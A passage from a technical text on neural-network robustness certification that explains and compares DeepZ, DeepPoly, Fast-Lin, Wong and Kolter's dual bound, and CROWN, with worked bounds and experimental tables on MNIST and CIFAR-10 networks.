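Singh and colleagues tested DeepZ on the first 100 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, with a limit of 10 minutes per run. They compared it with two other certifiers, AI2 and Fast-Lin, on a fully connected MNIST network of 610 ReLU units, for values of ε from 0.005 to 0.03. Fast-Lin, which Weng and colleagues published in the same year, works only on fully connected ReLU networks.

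DeepZ and Fast-Lin had the same verified robustness at every ε because they enclose each unstable ReLU between the same two lines, but DeepZ was up to 2.5 times faster. AI2 proved clearly fewer properties than either and took longer. All three ran on a single thread, so parallel processing doesn't explain the differences in speed.

The comparison with AI2 is good evidence that the band improves on splitting and joining, at least for a network of this kind. Because DeepZ tied with Fast-Lin, its advance over other work of 2018 was in speed, the range of networks it could handle, and protection against rounding errors, rather than in tightness for ReLU networks.

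One reviewer of Singh and colleagues' paper made much the same point about the submitted version, judging its ReLU method equivalent, or nearly so, to one in another 2018 paper and to earlier work by Kolter and Wong. The reviewer called the paper "an interesting albeit marginal addition to the state of the art" but praised its treatment of rounding and its support for more activation functions.

Singh and colleagues also tried a certifier by Dvijotham and colleagues, based on duality in optimisation, but it always ran out of time. The reviewer pointed out that they had used only a slow variant, so the result is weak evidence about the method in general. A variant based on interval arithmetic would probably have been much faster.

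### Results on larger networks

For the remaining experiments, Singh and colleagues used the parallel version of DeepZ. The table gives its results on large convolutional networks trained with DiffAI. The Skip network joins the outputs of two separate branches. The last row comes from the DeepPoly paper, in which Singh and colleagues repeated most of these measurements.

| Images | Network | Hidden units | ε | Verified robustness | Average time |
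|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ConvBig | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 5 s |
| MNIST | ConvBig | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% | 7 s |
| MNIST | ConvBig | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 17 s |
| MNIST | ConvSuper | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 133 s |
| MNIST | Skip | 71,650 | 0.1 | 95% | 29 s |
| CIFAR-10 | ConvBig | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50% | 39 s |
| CIFAR-10 | ConvBig | 62,464 | 0.008 | 33% | 46 s |

The running times are consistent with the explanation above of how long the ReLU step takes. Tripling ε on the same network, MNIST ConvBig, more than triples the time. ConvSuper has about two and a half times as many units as ConvBig but takes 27 times as long at the same ε. Two of ConvBig's four convolutional layers halve the height and width of the image, and none of ConvSuper's do, so ConvSuper's later layers probably have more neurons and more noise symbols.

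These networks are large, but they had been trained with DiffAI to be easy to certify. On an MNIST network of only 1,810 units with no such training, DeepZ proved 46% of the properties at ε = 0.01, compared with 97% on ConvSuper at ε = 0.1. How a network is trained can thus matter far more than its size. PGD training also helped on MNIST. On a fully connected network of 3,010 ReLU units trained with attacks at ε = 0.3, DeepZ proved 95% at ε = 0.04, in 22 seconds or less on average. On CIFAR-10, however, the defended fully connected networks were not much easier to certify than the undefended one.

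For sigmoid and tanh, Singh and colleagues used PGD-trained networks. DeepZ proved 74% at ε = 0.03 on fully connected MNIST networks of both kinds. On a convolutional MNIST architecture with 4,804 units, it proved 82% at ε = 0.1 with sigmoid but only 33% with tanh. Running times hardly changed with ε, because these bands add a noise symbol for every neuron whose input can vary at all. On CIFAR-10, the best sigmoid result was 82% for a fully connected network. The text gives ε for this result as 0.012, but the plot's axis ends at 0.0012, which is more plausible for such a network.

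All these percentages come from small samples. With 100 images, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The DeepPoly paper leaves out misclassified images, which makes the sample slightly smaller. Verified error on the whole test set counts those images as failures, so 97% verified robustness is not the same as 3% verified error.

The submitted version of the paper used only 10 images. One reviewer asked for about 100, and also considered the perturbations small for MNIST, where research on attacks typically used ε = 0.3. The published version tests ConvBig at that value, and DeepZ's score falls to 37%. Another reviewer found the submission's results much weaker than published verified error rates of around 5% at ε = 0.1 or more. This reviewer suspected that the training was responsible rather than the certifier, and suggested running DeepZ on the networks released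 by Kolter and Wong and by Mądry and colleagues. The published experiments don't include those networks.

The reviewers also asked for results from attacks such as PGD, which would have helped most in interpreting the low scores. An attack gives an upper limit on how many images can be robust, because any image on which it succeeds is not robust. If that limit is close to the share of images that DeepZ proves robust, DeepZ's bounds are tight enough. A wide gap could come from loose bounds or a weak attack. The reviewer particularly wanted to know whether tanh networks were less robust than others or only harder to certify. Singh and colleagues didn't add such attacks to the published version, so the 33% for the convolutional tanh network could mean either. On another tanh network, loose bounds were clearly the problem, because DeepPoly later proved most of the properties that DeepZ had failed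 to prove.

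## DeepPoly: one lower and one upper linear bound per neuron

DeepZ has to bound every activation function between parallel lines, because a zonotope is always symmetric. DeepPoly instead bounds each neuron from below by one linear function and from above by another, and the two can have different slopes. Singh and colleagues published DeepPoly the year after DeepZ. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) describes DeepPoly as one of the most widely used certifiers based on abstract interpretation.

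### Two linear bounds and two numbers

DeepPoly numbers the variables x1, x2, …, xn in the order in which the network computes them. As in the running network, every affine step and every activation gets its own variable. For each variable, DeepPoly stores two linear bounds and two numbers:

L_i ≤ x_i ≤ U_i and l_i ≤ x_i ≤ u_i.

L_i and U_i are each a constant plus a weighted sum of variables that come before x_i. For an input pixel, they are the ends of its range. A network with n variables therefore has 2n linear constraints, while a general polyhedron could need exponentially many.

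The shape consists of all points that satisfy the linear bounds. DeepPoly also maintains the invariant that every such point lies inside the intervals [l_i, u_i]. The intervals don't make the shape smaller, but they save time because DeepPoly can look up the input's range when it applies the rule for an activation function, instead of computing it again.

### The rule for ReLU

Let y = ReLU(x), with x in [l, u]. If the neuron is stable, DeepPoly is exact, and both linear bounds are x (when l ≥ 0) or 0 (when u ≤ 0). For an unstable neuron, the upper bound is the chord:

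y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

For the lower bound, any line y ≥ λx with λ between 0 and 1 is sound. When x is negative, λx is at most 0, and when x is positive, λx is at most x. DeepPoly considers only the two extremes:

- y ≥ 0, which together with the chord encloses a triangle of area ½ · u · (u − l);
- y ≥ x, which encloses a triangle of area ½ · (−l) · (u − l).

DeepPoly chooses the lower bound that gives the smaller area, so it uses 0 if u ≤ −l and x otherwise. This follows the shape of the ReLU, which is more like the constant 0 when the neuron's input is mostly negative and more like the identity when it is mostly positive.

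The interval for y is [λl, u]. If the lower bound is x, the interval starts at l, even though a ReLU never outputs a negative number. The linear bounds alone allow y to be as low as l, so an interval starting at 0 would break the invariant.

### Why DeepPoly keeps only one lower bound

The triangle relaxation uses both lower bounds at once and is tighter than either of DeepPoly's triangles, but when neurons are added, their numbers of lower bounds multiply. In the running network, x7 = x5 + x6. If x5 had the lower bounds 0 and x3, and x6 had 0 and x4, then x7 would have the four lower bounds 0, x3, x4 and x3 + x4. Together these would be exact, because x7 always equals the largest of them.

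A neuron with p unstable inputs through positive weights and q through negative weights would have 2^p lower bounds and 2^q upper bounds. With p = 100, it would have about 10^30 lower bounds after a single layer.

In their 2025 monograph, Singh and colleagues note that DeepPoly's four constraints per neuron could describe the whole triangle if the linear lower bound were x, the lower end of the interval were 0, and the interval counted as part of the shape. Standard implementations don't do this because their way of computing bounds can't use the extra constraint.

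### Back-substitution

DeepPoly represents affine layers exactly. If x_i = v + Σ w_j x_j, it uses that expression as both the lower and the upper linear bound. The harder step is finding the interval [l_i, u_i]. Substituting the intervals of the x_j would be sound but, like box arithmetic, would ignore how these variables depend on each other.

DeepPoly instead traces the expression back to the inputs. To find l_i, it proceeds as follows:

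1. Start with the affine expression for x_i.
2. Replace every variable that has a positive coefficient by its linear lower bound, and every variable that has a negative coefficient by its linear upper bound.
3. Collect the terms, so that contributions of the same earlier variable add up or cancel.
4. Repeat until only input variables remain, then insert the worst end of each input's range.

In a formula, one step takes v + Σ w_j x_j to

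v + Σ ( max(0, w_j) · L_j + min(w_j, 0) · U_j ).

For u_i, L_j and U_j swap roles. The process must end because the highest variable index in the expression decreases at every step. It is sound because each replacement never increases the value of the expression, so the resulting lower bound can't exceed the true minimum.

The last step has a closed-form solution. If the expression has become b + Σ a_k x_k, where the x_k are pixels, and the region is the L-infinity ball of radius ε around an image c, then the minimum is b + Σ a_k c_k − ε Σ |a_k|. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026), which applies DeepPoly to networks for transmitting data, gives the corresponding formula for balls in other norms, where another norm of the coefficients replaces Σ |a_k|.

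Back-substitution is the slowest part of the analysis. Substituting through one fully connected layer of n neurons means multiplying n coefficients by an n × n weight matrix, which takes n² multiplications. With L layers, the time for one neuron is therefore of order n² · L. In a network with ten layers of 1,000 neurons, each bound on a neuron in the last layer takes about 10 million multiplications, and the bounds for the whole network take about 10^11. By comparison, the ReLU rule takes constant time per neuron.

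Users can get looser bounds faster by stopping the substitution at an earlier layer and inserting the stored intervals there, or by tracing only some neurons all the way back. Another variant in the 2025 monograph evaluates the expression at every layer during back-substitution and keeps the best value. Linear programming would find the tightest interval that the linear constraints allow, but it would require solving two problems per neuron. According to Singh and colleagues, back-substitution gives bounds of similar quality in less time.

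The DeepPoly paper proves by hand that each transformer is sound and preserves the invariant. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) automates this kind of proof. It writes the rules for a version of DeepPoly that always uses 0 as the lower bound of an unstable ReLU, and they take about 20 lines in a special-purpose language. The paper's tool, ProveSound, turns the claim that such rules are sound for every network into queries that a standard solver can resolve. It checks a certifier's mathematics but not the much longer programs that implement it.

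### DeepPoly on the running network

The table shows DeepPoly's bounds for every variable after the inputs. Three ReLUs have the input range [−2, 2]. For these, the two possible triangles have the same area, and DeepPoly uses the lower bound 0.

| Variable | Linear lower bound | Linear upper bound | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| x3 | x1 + x2 | x1 + x2 | [−2, 2] |
| x4 | x1 − x2 | x1 − x2 | [−2, 2] |
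| x5 | 0 | 0.5x3 + 1 | [0, 2] |
| x6 | 0 | 0.5x4 + 1 | [0, 2] |
| x7 | x5 + x6 | x5 + x6 | [0, 3] |
| x8 | x5 − x6 | x5 − x6 | [−2, 2] |
| x9 | x7 | x7 | [0, 3] |
| x10 | 0 | 0.5x8 + 1 | [0, 2] |
| x11 | x9 + x10 + 1 | x9 + x10 + 1 | [1, 5.5] |
| x12 | x10 | x10 | [0, 2] |

For the upper end of x7, back-substitution gives

x7 = x5 + x6 ≤ (0.5x3 + 1) + (0.5x4 + 1) = 0.5(x1 + x2) + 0.5(x1 − x2) + 2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

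The x2 terms cancel, which can't happen in box arithmetic, so the bound is 3 instead of 4. The true maximum is 2, and the gap comes from the chords. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, for example, x5 and x6 are both 1, but their upper bounds are both 1.5.

Replacing x5 and x6 by 0 gives the lower bound x7 ≥ 0. This makes the ReLU that computes x9 stable, so DeepPoly sets x9 = x7 exactly. DeepZ's lower bound for x7 was −1, so it had to approximate this ReLU as well.

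The property to prove is x11 > x12. As with boxes, subtracting the two output intervals, [1, 5.5] and [0, 2], doesn't prove it. The subtraction only places x11 − x12 in [−1, 5.5], because the intervals don't record that both outputs depend on x10.

DeepPoly therefore adds a variable x13 = x11 − x12, as if the network had one more affine layer, and applies back-substitution to it:

x13 = (x9 + x10 + 1) − x10 = x9 + 1 = x7 + 1 = x5 + x6 + 1.

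The x10 terms cancel before DeepPoly replaces x10 by a bound. The lower bounds of x5 and x6 then give x13 ≥ 1, and their upper bounds give x13 ≤ x1 + 3 ≤ 4. The margin is therefore in [1, 4], which proves the property. The true range is [1, 3], and DeepZ's was [0.25, 4]. If the bias of x11 is 0.5 instead of 1, DeepPoly's range becomes [0.5, 3.5], which still proves the property, while DeepZ fails to prove it. For a classifier with more labels, DeepPoly adds one such difference for each wrong label.

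The result depends on how DeepPoly resolves the tie at x5 and x6. Using x3 and x4 as their lower bounds would give the same areas, but the resulting bound x7 ≥ x3 + x4 = 2x1 would allow x7 to fall to −2. The next ReLU would have the input range [−2, 3], and under the area rule, x9 would get the lower bound x7. The margin's lower bound would be 2x1 + 1, whose minimum is −1, so the proof would fail. Area is therefore only a rough guide to which lower bound helps, and later certifiers optimise the slope for the property being verified.

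### Sigmoid, tanh and max pooling

Sigmoid and tanh curve upwards for negative inputs and downwards for positive ones. For such a function f on the interval [l, u], DeepPoly uses two slopes: the slope of the chord, λ = (f(u) − f(l))/(u − l), and the smaller of the slopes at the two endpoints, λ′ = min(f′(l), f′(u)). DeepZ also uses λ′.

- **Lower bound:** f(l) + λ(x − l) if l > 0, and f(l) + λ′(x − l) otherwise.
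- **Upper bound:** f(u) + λ(x − u) if u ≤ 0, and f(u) + λ′(x − u) otherwise.

If all inputs are positive, the chord lies below the curve, and DeepPoly uses it as the lower bound. If none are positive, the chord lies above the curve, and DeepPoly uses it as the upper bound. If the interval contains both signs, the chord may cross the curve, so DeepPoly uses the slope λ′ for both bounds. In every case the output interval is [f(l), f(u)], the exact range.

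For max pooling, DeepPoly checks whether the lower end of one input's interval exceeds the upper ends of all the others. If so, that input is always the largest, and the output equals it exactly. Otherwise, DeepPoly uses the input with the largest lower end as the output's lower bound, and the largest upper end, a constant, as its upper bound.

This constant discards all information about how the output depends on the inputs. *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (2021) reports that the loss of tightness is significant in networks for three-dimensional point data, where a single pooling step can cover thousands of neurons, and proposes an upper bound that keeps the dependence. *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) gives a simple formula. Let input i have the largest upper end and input j the second largest. Unless input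 i is certain to be the maximum,

y ≤ u_j + (u_i − u_j)/(u_i − l_i) · (x_i − l_i).

For example, if y = max(a, b) with a in [0, 4] and b in [1, 2], DeepPoly uses the bounds b ≤ y ≤ 4, while the formula gives the upper bound y ≤ 2 + 0.5a. At a = 0, this lowers the upper bound from 4 to 2, the tightest possible at that point.

### Comparing the areas with DeepZ

For an unstable ReLU, DeepZ's band has area −ul, and DeepPoly's triangle has area

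½ · min(u, −l) · (u − l).

If m is the smaller of u and −l and M is the larger, DeepZ's area is mM and DeepPoly's is ½m(m + M). Since m + M is at most 2M, DeepPoly's area is never larger than DeepZ's, and the two are equal only when u = −l. The triangle relaxation has half of DeepZ's area, and DeepPoly gets closer to that half as the interval becomes more lopsided.

| Input interval | DeepZ | DeepPoly | Triangle relaxation |
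|---|---|---|---|
| [−2, 2] | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| [−1, 3] | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| [−1, 9] | 9 | 5 | 4.5 |

DeepPoly's shape has a smaller area than DeepZ's but doesn't fit inside it. On [−2, 2], DeepPoly excludes all negative outputs, which DeepZ allows. But at x = 2, where ReLU outputs exactly 2, DeepPoly allows anything from 0 to 2, while DeepZ allows only 1 to 2. On [−1, 3], DeepPoly allows outputs as low as −1 and DeepZ only as low as −0.75, so DeepZ's bound is sometimes tighter.

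Singh and colleagues also call the two domains as a whole incomparable in general, but add that DeepPoly often gives tighter results in practice. Zonotopes can't represent DeepPoly's triangles, and some zonotopes aren't DeepPoly shapes. On the small network from their monograph, the true margin is at least 0.2. DeepZ computes a lower bound of about 0.12 on this margin, while DeepPoly computes exactly 0.2. The unstable neuron has the input range [−0.7, 0.5], so DeepPoly uses the lower bound 0, which is the neuron's true output at the worst input.

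For sigmoid and tanh, how DeepPoly compares with DeepZ depends on the signs of the inputs. For the sigmoid on [1, 3], both methods use the same upper line, which touches the curve at x = 3 and has slope 0.045. DeepZ's lower line is parallel to it, while DeepPoly's is the chord, with slope 0.111. DeepZ's lines enclose an area of 0.262, and DeepPoly's enclose half that, 0.131. On [−2, 2], the two enclosures are the same.

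DeepPoly's rule for these functions therefore changes abruptly at zero. For the sigmoid, the area between the bounds is about 0.47 on [0.01, 3] but about 0.96 on [−0.01, 3], because DeepPoly can no longer use the chord as the lower bound.

### Experiments on fully connected networks

Singh and colleagues used the same 100 test images per dataset as for DeepZ. They first repeated the comparison of DeepZ, AI2 and Fast-Lin on the MNIST network with 610 hidden units, adding DeepPoly. DeepPoly was the fastest of the four and proved the most properties.

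They then compared the parallel versions of DeepPoly and DeepZ on larger networks. The table lists the ε values for which the paper gives exact scores. For each network, the speedup is the largest that Singh and colleagues report at any ε.

| Images | Activation | Hidden units | ε | DeepZ proved | DeepPoly proved | DeepPoly's speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ReLU | 1,810 | 0.01 | 46% | 69% | up to 4× |
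| MNIST | ReLU | 4,106 | 0.01 | 58% | 79% | up to 2.5× |
| MNIST | sigmoid | 3,010 | 0.03 | 23% | 80% | over 2× |
| MNIST | tanh | 3,010 | 0.015 | 1% | 94% | over 2× |
| CIFAR-10 | ReLU | 610 | 0.001 | 42% | 65% | up to 7× |
| CIFAR-10 | ReLU | 1,810 | 0.001 | 33% | 53% | up to 5× |
| CIFAR-10 | ReLU | 7,178 | 0.001 | 64% | 84% | up to 4.5× |

On the ReLU networks, the share of properties proved was about 20 percentage points higher with DeepPoly than with DeepZ in every case. DeepPoly's smaller areas explain only part of this difference. The gains also accumulate from layer to layer, because tighter ranges in one layer leave fewer unstable neurons in the next. Singh and colleagues counted the unstable neurons in two of the MNIST networks and found fewer with DeepPoly than with DeepZ at every ε.

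The gap is much wider for sigmoid and tanh. The two certifiers enclose these functions identically when the input can have either sign, so DeepPoly's advantage must start at neurons whose inputs cannot change sign, where its enclosure has half the area. The tighter bounds at these neurons then narrow the input ranges of later neurons.

The size of this gap depends heavily on the network and on ε. On the sigmoid network, DeepZ's score begins to drop sharply only at ε = 0.02. In the DeepZ paper, DeepZ had proved 74% at ε = 0.03 on sigmoid and tanh networks of the same size, also trained with PGD. The networks in the DeepPoly paper were evidently much harder for DeepZ, perhaps because their training used weaker attacks. The difference between 94% and 1% is therefore not typical, but it shows that DeepZ's bounds can be far too loose on a robust network.

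### Convolutional networks, where DeepZ is faster

The order of speed is reversed on convolutional networks. The next table gives all the results for the large networks, which Singh and colleagues trained with DiffAI. The times are averages per image.

| Images | Network | ε | DeepZ proved | DeepPoly proved | DeepZ time | DeepPoly time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ConvBig | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 5 s | 50 s |
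| MNIST | ConvBig | 0.2 | 79% | 78% | 7 s | 61 s |
| MNIST | ConvBig | 0.3 | 37% | 43% | 17 s | 88 s |
| MNIST | ConvSuper | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 133 s | 400 s |
| CIFAR-10 | ConvBig | 0.006 | 50% | 52% | 39 s | 322 s |
| CIFAR-10 | ConvBig | 0.008 | 33% | 40% | 46 s | 331 s |

DeepZ is 3 to 10 times faster than DeepPoly in every row. Singh and colleagues attribute this to sparsity. A neuron in a convolutional layer depends only on the few neurons under its filter, so most of the weights in the equivalent matrix are zero. DeepZ combines the affine forms of those few neurons once and reuses the result in the next layer. DeepPoly traces each neuron's expression back to the input separately, and the expression involves more neurons at each layer on the way.

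DeepZ doesn't have this advantage in a fully connected layer, where each neuron combines the forms of all neurons in the previous layer. If most neurons are unstable, these forms are so long that combining them takes about as many multiplications as tracing one bound back to the input. The number of multiplications alone therefore doesn't explain why DeepPoly was several times faster on fully connected networks, and some of the difference may come from the implementation.

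DeepPoly's gain in tightness is also smaller here. It proves 6 or 7 percentage points more than DeepZ at the largest ε for each ConvBig network. At ε = 0.1 the two are level, and at ε = 0.2 DeepZ proves 79% and DeepPoly 78%, a difference of about one image. Singh and colleagues found the same pattern on smaller convolutional networks trained with DiffAI. On MNIST, DeepZ proved slightly more for ε up to 0.10, but at 0.12 it proved 53% and DeepPoly 70%. On CIFAR-10, DeepZ was slightly ahead at 0.008 and DeepPoly at 0.012.

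These results contradict the paper's claim elsewhere that DeepPoly was always tighter than the other tools on the benchmarks. They are consistent with neither domain containing the other. DiffAI also uses zonotopes in training, which may produce networks that suit DeepZ's bounds. DeepZ was often the better choice in 2019 for convolutional networks with small perturbations, because it proved about as much in a fraction of the time. But DeepPoly's rules treat the neurons of a layer independently, which later versions use to run on graphics processors.

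Singh and colleagues also expected that their tighter transformers would help to train more robust networks. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) found that this doesn't generally work, even though tight relaxations can work well for proving properties of a finished network. In experiments with five relaxations and four datasets, training with tighter relaxations mostly produced networks with lower certified robustness, and none of the tight ones consistently beat plain boxes. The paper attributes this to some tight relaxations making the training loss harder to optimise, because it jumps or is too sensitive to small changes in the weights.

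### Proving robustness to rotation

Singh and colleagues used DeepPoly for what they believe was the first proof that a network is robust to image rotations that use interpolation. Rotating an image changes all of its pixels together. For each pixel of the new image, a program finds the point in the old image that moves there. This point usually lies between pixels, so the program interpolates by taking a weighted average of the pixels near it.

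The experiment used one MNIST image of the digit 3 and the network with 610 hidden units. The region contained every image made by changing each pixel by up to 0.001 and then rotating the result by any angle from −45 to 65 degrees. Since DeepPoly needs a range for each pixel, the rotation program ran on intervals instead of numbers, which gives a box that contains all the rotated images.

A single box for all 110 degrees is far too large because it includes images that combine one pixel from a rotation to the left with another from a rotation to the right. Singh and colleagues therefore divided the angles into batches, computed a box for each and ran DeepPoly on every box. If the network gives the right label to every image in all the boxes, it does so for every angle.

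They also divided each batch into smaller parts for the interval calculation and then took the smallest box around the results. Interval arithmetic overestimates more when the range of angles is wide, so this gives a tighter box without more runs of DeepPoly. They tried four combinations:

| Batches | Parts per batch | Time to compute boxes | Time for DeepPoly | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 s | 1.9 s | no |
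| 1 | 10,000 | 22.2 s | 1.8 s | no |
| 220 | 1 | 1.2 s | 5 min 51 s | no |
| 220 | 300 | 2 min 29 s | 5 min 30 s | yes |

With one batch divided into 10,000 parts, the box is nearly as small as a box around all the rotated images can be, but it still contains too many images that are not rotations of the original. Using 220 batches reduces each one to half a degree, but some pixel ranges are still too wide unless the batches are divided further. The proof succeeds only with both multiple batches and further division, using 66,000 parts in total and 220 runs of DeepPoly.

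The result showed that such proofs were possible, but it took eight minutes for one image on a small network, which is too slow to be practical. Much of the difficulty comes from the boxes, which don't record that a single angle determines all the pixels. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunovic, Baader and colleagues, 2019) replaced the boxes with linear bounds. Its system, DeepG, encloses each pixel between two linear functions of the angle, so back-substitution can continue past the pixels to the angle itself. To find these functions, DeepG fits lines to the pixel's values at a sample of angles and then moves the lines outwards far enough to bound the values at the angles in between.

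Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, reformulated DeepG's calculations for graphics processors, with the eventual aim of verifying networks that detect runways for landing aircraft. On the first 100 MNIST test images, with rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, DeepG and the new version, Super-DeepG, both certified all 98 images that the network classified correctly. DeepG took 211 seconds per image and Super-DeepG took 0.40 seconds. On CIFAR-10, with rotations of up to 10 degrees, the network classified 74% of the images correctly and both systems certified 65%, but the time per image fell from about 40 minutes to 7.6 seconds. Part of the speedup comes from hardware, since DeepG ran on an ordinary processor. These proofs cover only the rotation of a fixed image, whereas the 2019 proof also allowed a change of 0.001 per pixel.

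## Fast-Lin, CROWN and the choice of slope

DeepZ and DeepPoly grew out of program analysis. In 2017 and 2018, machine-learning researchers reached nearly the same bounds without abstract domains, by treating certification as an optimisation problem. In their formulation, the certifier can choose the slope of the line below each ReLU. DeepPoly sets this slope by comparing areas, which can give a looser final bound, as we saw in the running example. Later certifiers search for the slopes that give the best final bound.

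### Fast-Lin and DeepZ compute the same numbers

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, introduced Fast-Lin, the certifier that tied with DeepZ in the experiments described earlier. For an unstable ReLU with input range [l, u], it uses two parallel lines:

λx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ λ(x − l), with λ = u/(u − l).

These are the edges of DeepZ's band. Fast-Lin works layer by layer from the first, finding each neuron's range by back-substitution, as DeepPoly does, instead of with noise symbols.

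In the running network, λ is 0.5 for x5 and x6, so x5 lies between 0.5x3 and 0.5x3 + 1, and x6 between 0.5x4 and 0.5x4 + 1. For their sum x7, this gives

x7 ≥ 0.5(x1 + x2) + 0.5(x1 − x2) = x1 ≥ −1 and x7 ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

DeepZ gives the same range, [−1, 3]. The next ReLU has slope 0.75, so the margin between the two scores is at least 0.75x1 + 1. The minimum of this expression is 0.25, which is also DeepZ's bound.

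Fast-Lin and DeepZ agree on every feedforward ReLU network, apart from rounding. Fast-Lin's two lines are parallel, so replacing a ReLU with either one multiplies its coefficient by λ, and the choice affects only the constant. If C is the coefficient of a ReLU's output in the final expression, the upper line adds −Cλl and the lower line adds nothing. DeepZ writes the output as λx + μ + μe, where e is the new noise symbol and 2μ = −λl. As e runs from −1 to 1, C(μ + μe) runs between 0 and −Cλl, which are the two constants Fast-Lin can add. Both methods therefore compute the same ranges in the first layer, which give the same slopes for the second, and so on to the output.

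This also explains why DeepZ can work forwards while DeepPoly has to work backwards. If the lines have different slopes, the coefficients of earlier variables depend on which line the certifier uses. That choice depends on signs it can compute only by working back from the end.

Weng and colleagues measured certified radii instead of verified robustness. For each image and a randomly chosen wrong label, they used binary search to find the largest ε at which the proof succeeded. On a two-layer MNIST network with 20 neurons per layer, Fast-Lin's average radius over 100 images was 0.031. Reluplex, which is exact, gave an average of 0.078, and the attack they used needed an average perturbation of 0.081. Fast-Lin was more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex.

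Weng and colleagues also solved linear programs with the full triangle relaxation at every neuron, which raised the radius only to 0.032. So using parallel lines instead of triangles accounts for very little of the gap between 0.031 and 0.078 on this network. On a network with 1,024 neurons per layer, linear programming gave a radius of 0.034 in 21 seconds per image, while Fast-Lin gave 0.031 in 0.16 seconds.

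### Wong and Kolter's dual bound

A few months before Fast-Lin, Wong and Kolter (2017) derived the same bounds from linear programming in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*. They replaced each unstable ReLU with its triangle relaxation and minimized the margin between two scores under those constraints. This linear program has a variable for every neuron, so it is too slow to solve for each image and label.

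Every linear program that minimises something has a dual, a maximisation problem in which any permitted solution, even a poor one, gives a valid lower bound on the original minimum. Wong and Kolter showed that the dual of their program has the form of a network that runs backwards, much like the one that computes gradients in training. At each unstable ReLU, this network multiplies the incoming value by u/(u − l) if the value has one sign, and by a freely chosen number α between 0 and 1 if it has the other. Here u/(u − l) is the slope of the chord above the ReLU, and α is the slope of the line below it.

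Wong and Kolter set α to u/(u − l) everywhere instead of searching for the best value. This makes the two lines parallel and the whole backward pass linear. Weng and colleagues note that their procedure for computing layer bounds then coincides with Wong and Kolter's, although Weng and colleagues chose these lines for speed and Wong and Kolter gave a different justification.

Wong and Kolter wanted to use the bound for training. One backward pass computes it, so they could adjust a network's weights to reduce the worst error the bound allows. One of their convolutional MNIST networks provably has a test error below 5.8% under any perturbation up to ε = 0.1.

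### CROWN: a slope for each neuron

In *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), some of whom had worked on Fast-Lin, introduced CROWN, which drops the requirement that the lines be parallel. For an unstable ReLU, CROWN keeps the chord as the upper line and allows any lower line αx with α between 0 and 1. Fast-Lin is the special case α = u/(u − l).

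CROWN chooses α to make the area between the lower line and the ReLU as small as possible. This area is

½αl² + ½(1 − α)u².

The area between the upper and lower lines changes linearly with α, so its minimum over [0, 1] is reached at α = 0 or α = 1. CROWN takes α = 1 if u ≥ |l| and α = 0 otherwise. DeepPoly, published at about the same time, uses the same rule except when u = |l|, where it takes α = 0. On ReLU networks without such ties, the two methods use the same lines and the same backward substitution, so they compute the same bounds. Both take time of order m²n³ for m layers of n neurons.

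Ties are rare when the weights are ordinary decimals, but the running network has three. In that network, CROWN's rule as printed gives x5 and x6 the lower bounds x3 and x4, and the proof fails with these bounds. DeepPoly proves the property, and the results differ only because the two methods resolve ties differently.

The methods differ in more substantial ways outside ReLU networks and L-infinity balls.

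- **Smooth functions.** When the input of a sigmoid or tanh can have either sign, CROWN draws the upper line from the left end of the curve so that it touches the curve further right, and finds the point of contact by binary search. It draws the lower line from the right end in the same way. For the sigmoid on [−2, 2], these lines have slope 0.204 and enclose an area of about 0.22, while DeepPoly's have slope 0.105 and enclose 1.37. In exchange, CROWN's lines allow outputs from 0.065 to 0.935, whereas DeepPoly's output range is exact, 0.119 to 0.881.
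- **Quadratic bounds.** CROWN can replace one of the two lines by a parabola. The final step is then a convex quadratic problem instead of a formula, provided that the parabola is on the correct side. Zhang and colleagues report results with parabolas only for two-layer networks.
- **Input norms.** DeepPoly starts from an interval for each pixel. CROWN also handles balls in which the total change (the L1 norm) or the Euclidean distance (the L2 norm) is at most ε. If the final linear bound has coefficients a, the worst case subtracts ε times the largest |a_k| for L1 and ε times the Euclidean length of a for L2.

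Zhang and colleagues compared CROWN with Fast-Lin on the same images and random target labels. The table gives average certified radii in the L-infinity norm, next to the average perturbation size that an attack needed.

| Images | Layers × neurons | Fast-Lin | CROWN | Gain | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2 × 1,024 | 0.0308 | 0.0335 | 9% | 0.129 |
| MNIST | 3 × 1,024 | 0.0222 | 0.0258 | 16% | 0.148 |
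| MNIST | 4 × 1,024 | 0.0082 | 0.0100 | 21% | 0.130 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 × 2,048 | 0.00170 | 0.00212 | 25% | 0.0235 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 × 2,048 | 0.00090 | 0.00114 | 27% | 0.0187 |
| CIFAR-10 | 7 × 1,024 | 0.00134 | 0.00169 | 26% | 0.0218 |

On MNIST the gain grows with depth, as expected if tighter ranges in one layer also help the next. The extra time is moderate, with an image on the four-layer network taking 3.6 seconds instead of 1.5. But the certified radius on this network is still only a thirteenth of the distance at which the attack succeeds. Even with a better slope rule, these bounds remain very loose on deep networks that were not trained to be certifiable.

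### Why the smallest area can give a worse bound

For a single neuron, consider

y = ReLU(x) − x/2, with x in [−2, 2].

This equals |x|/2, so its true range is [0, 1]. An ordinary ReLU network can compute it by adding a second, stable neuron, ReLU(x + 2), and subtracting half of its output.

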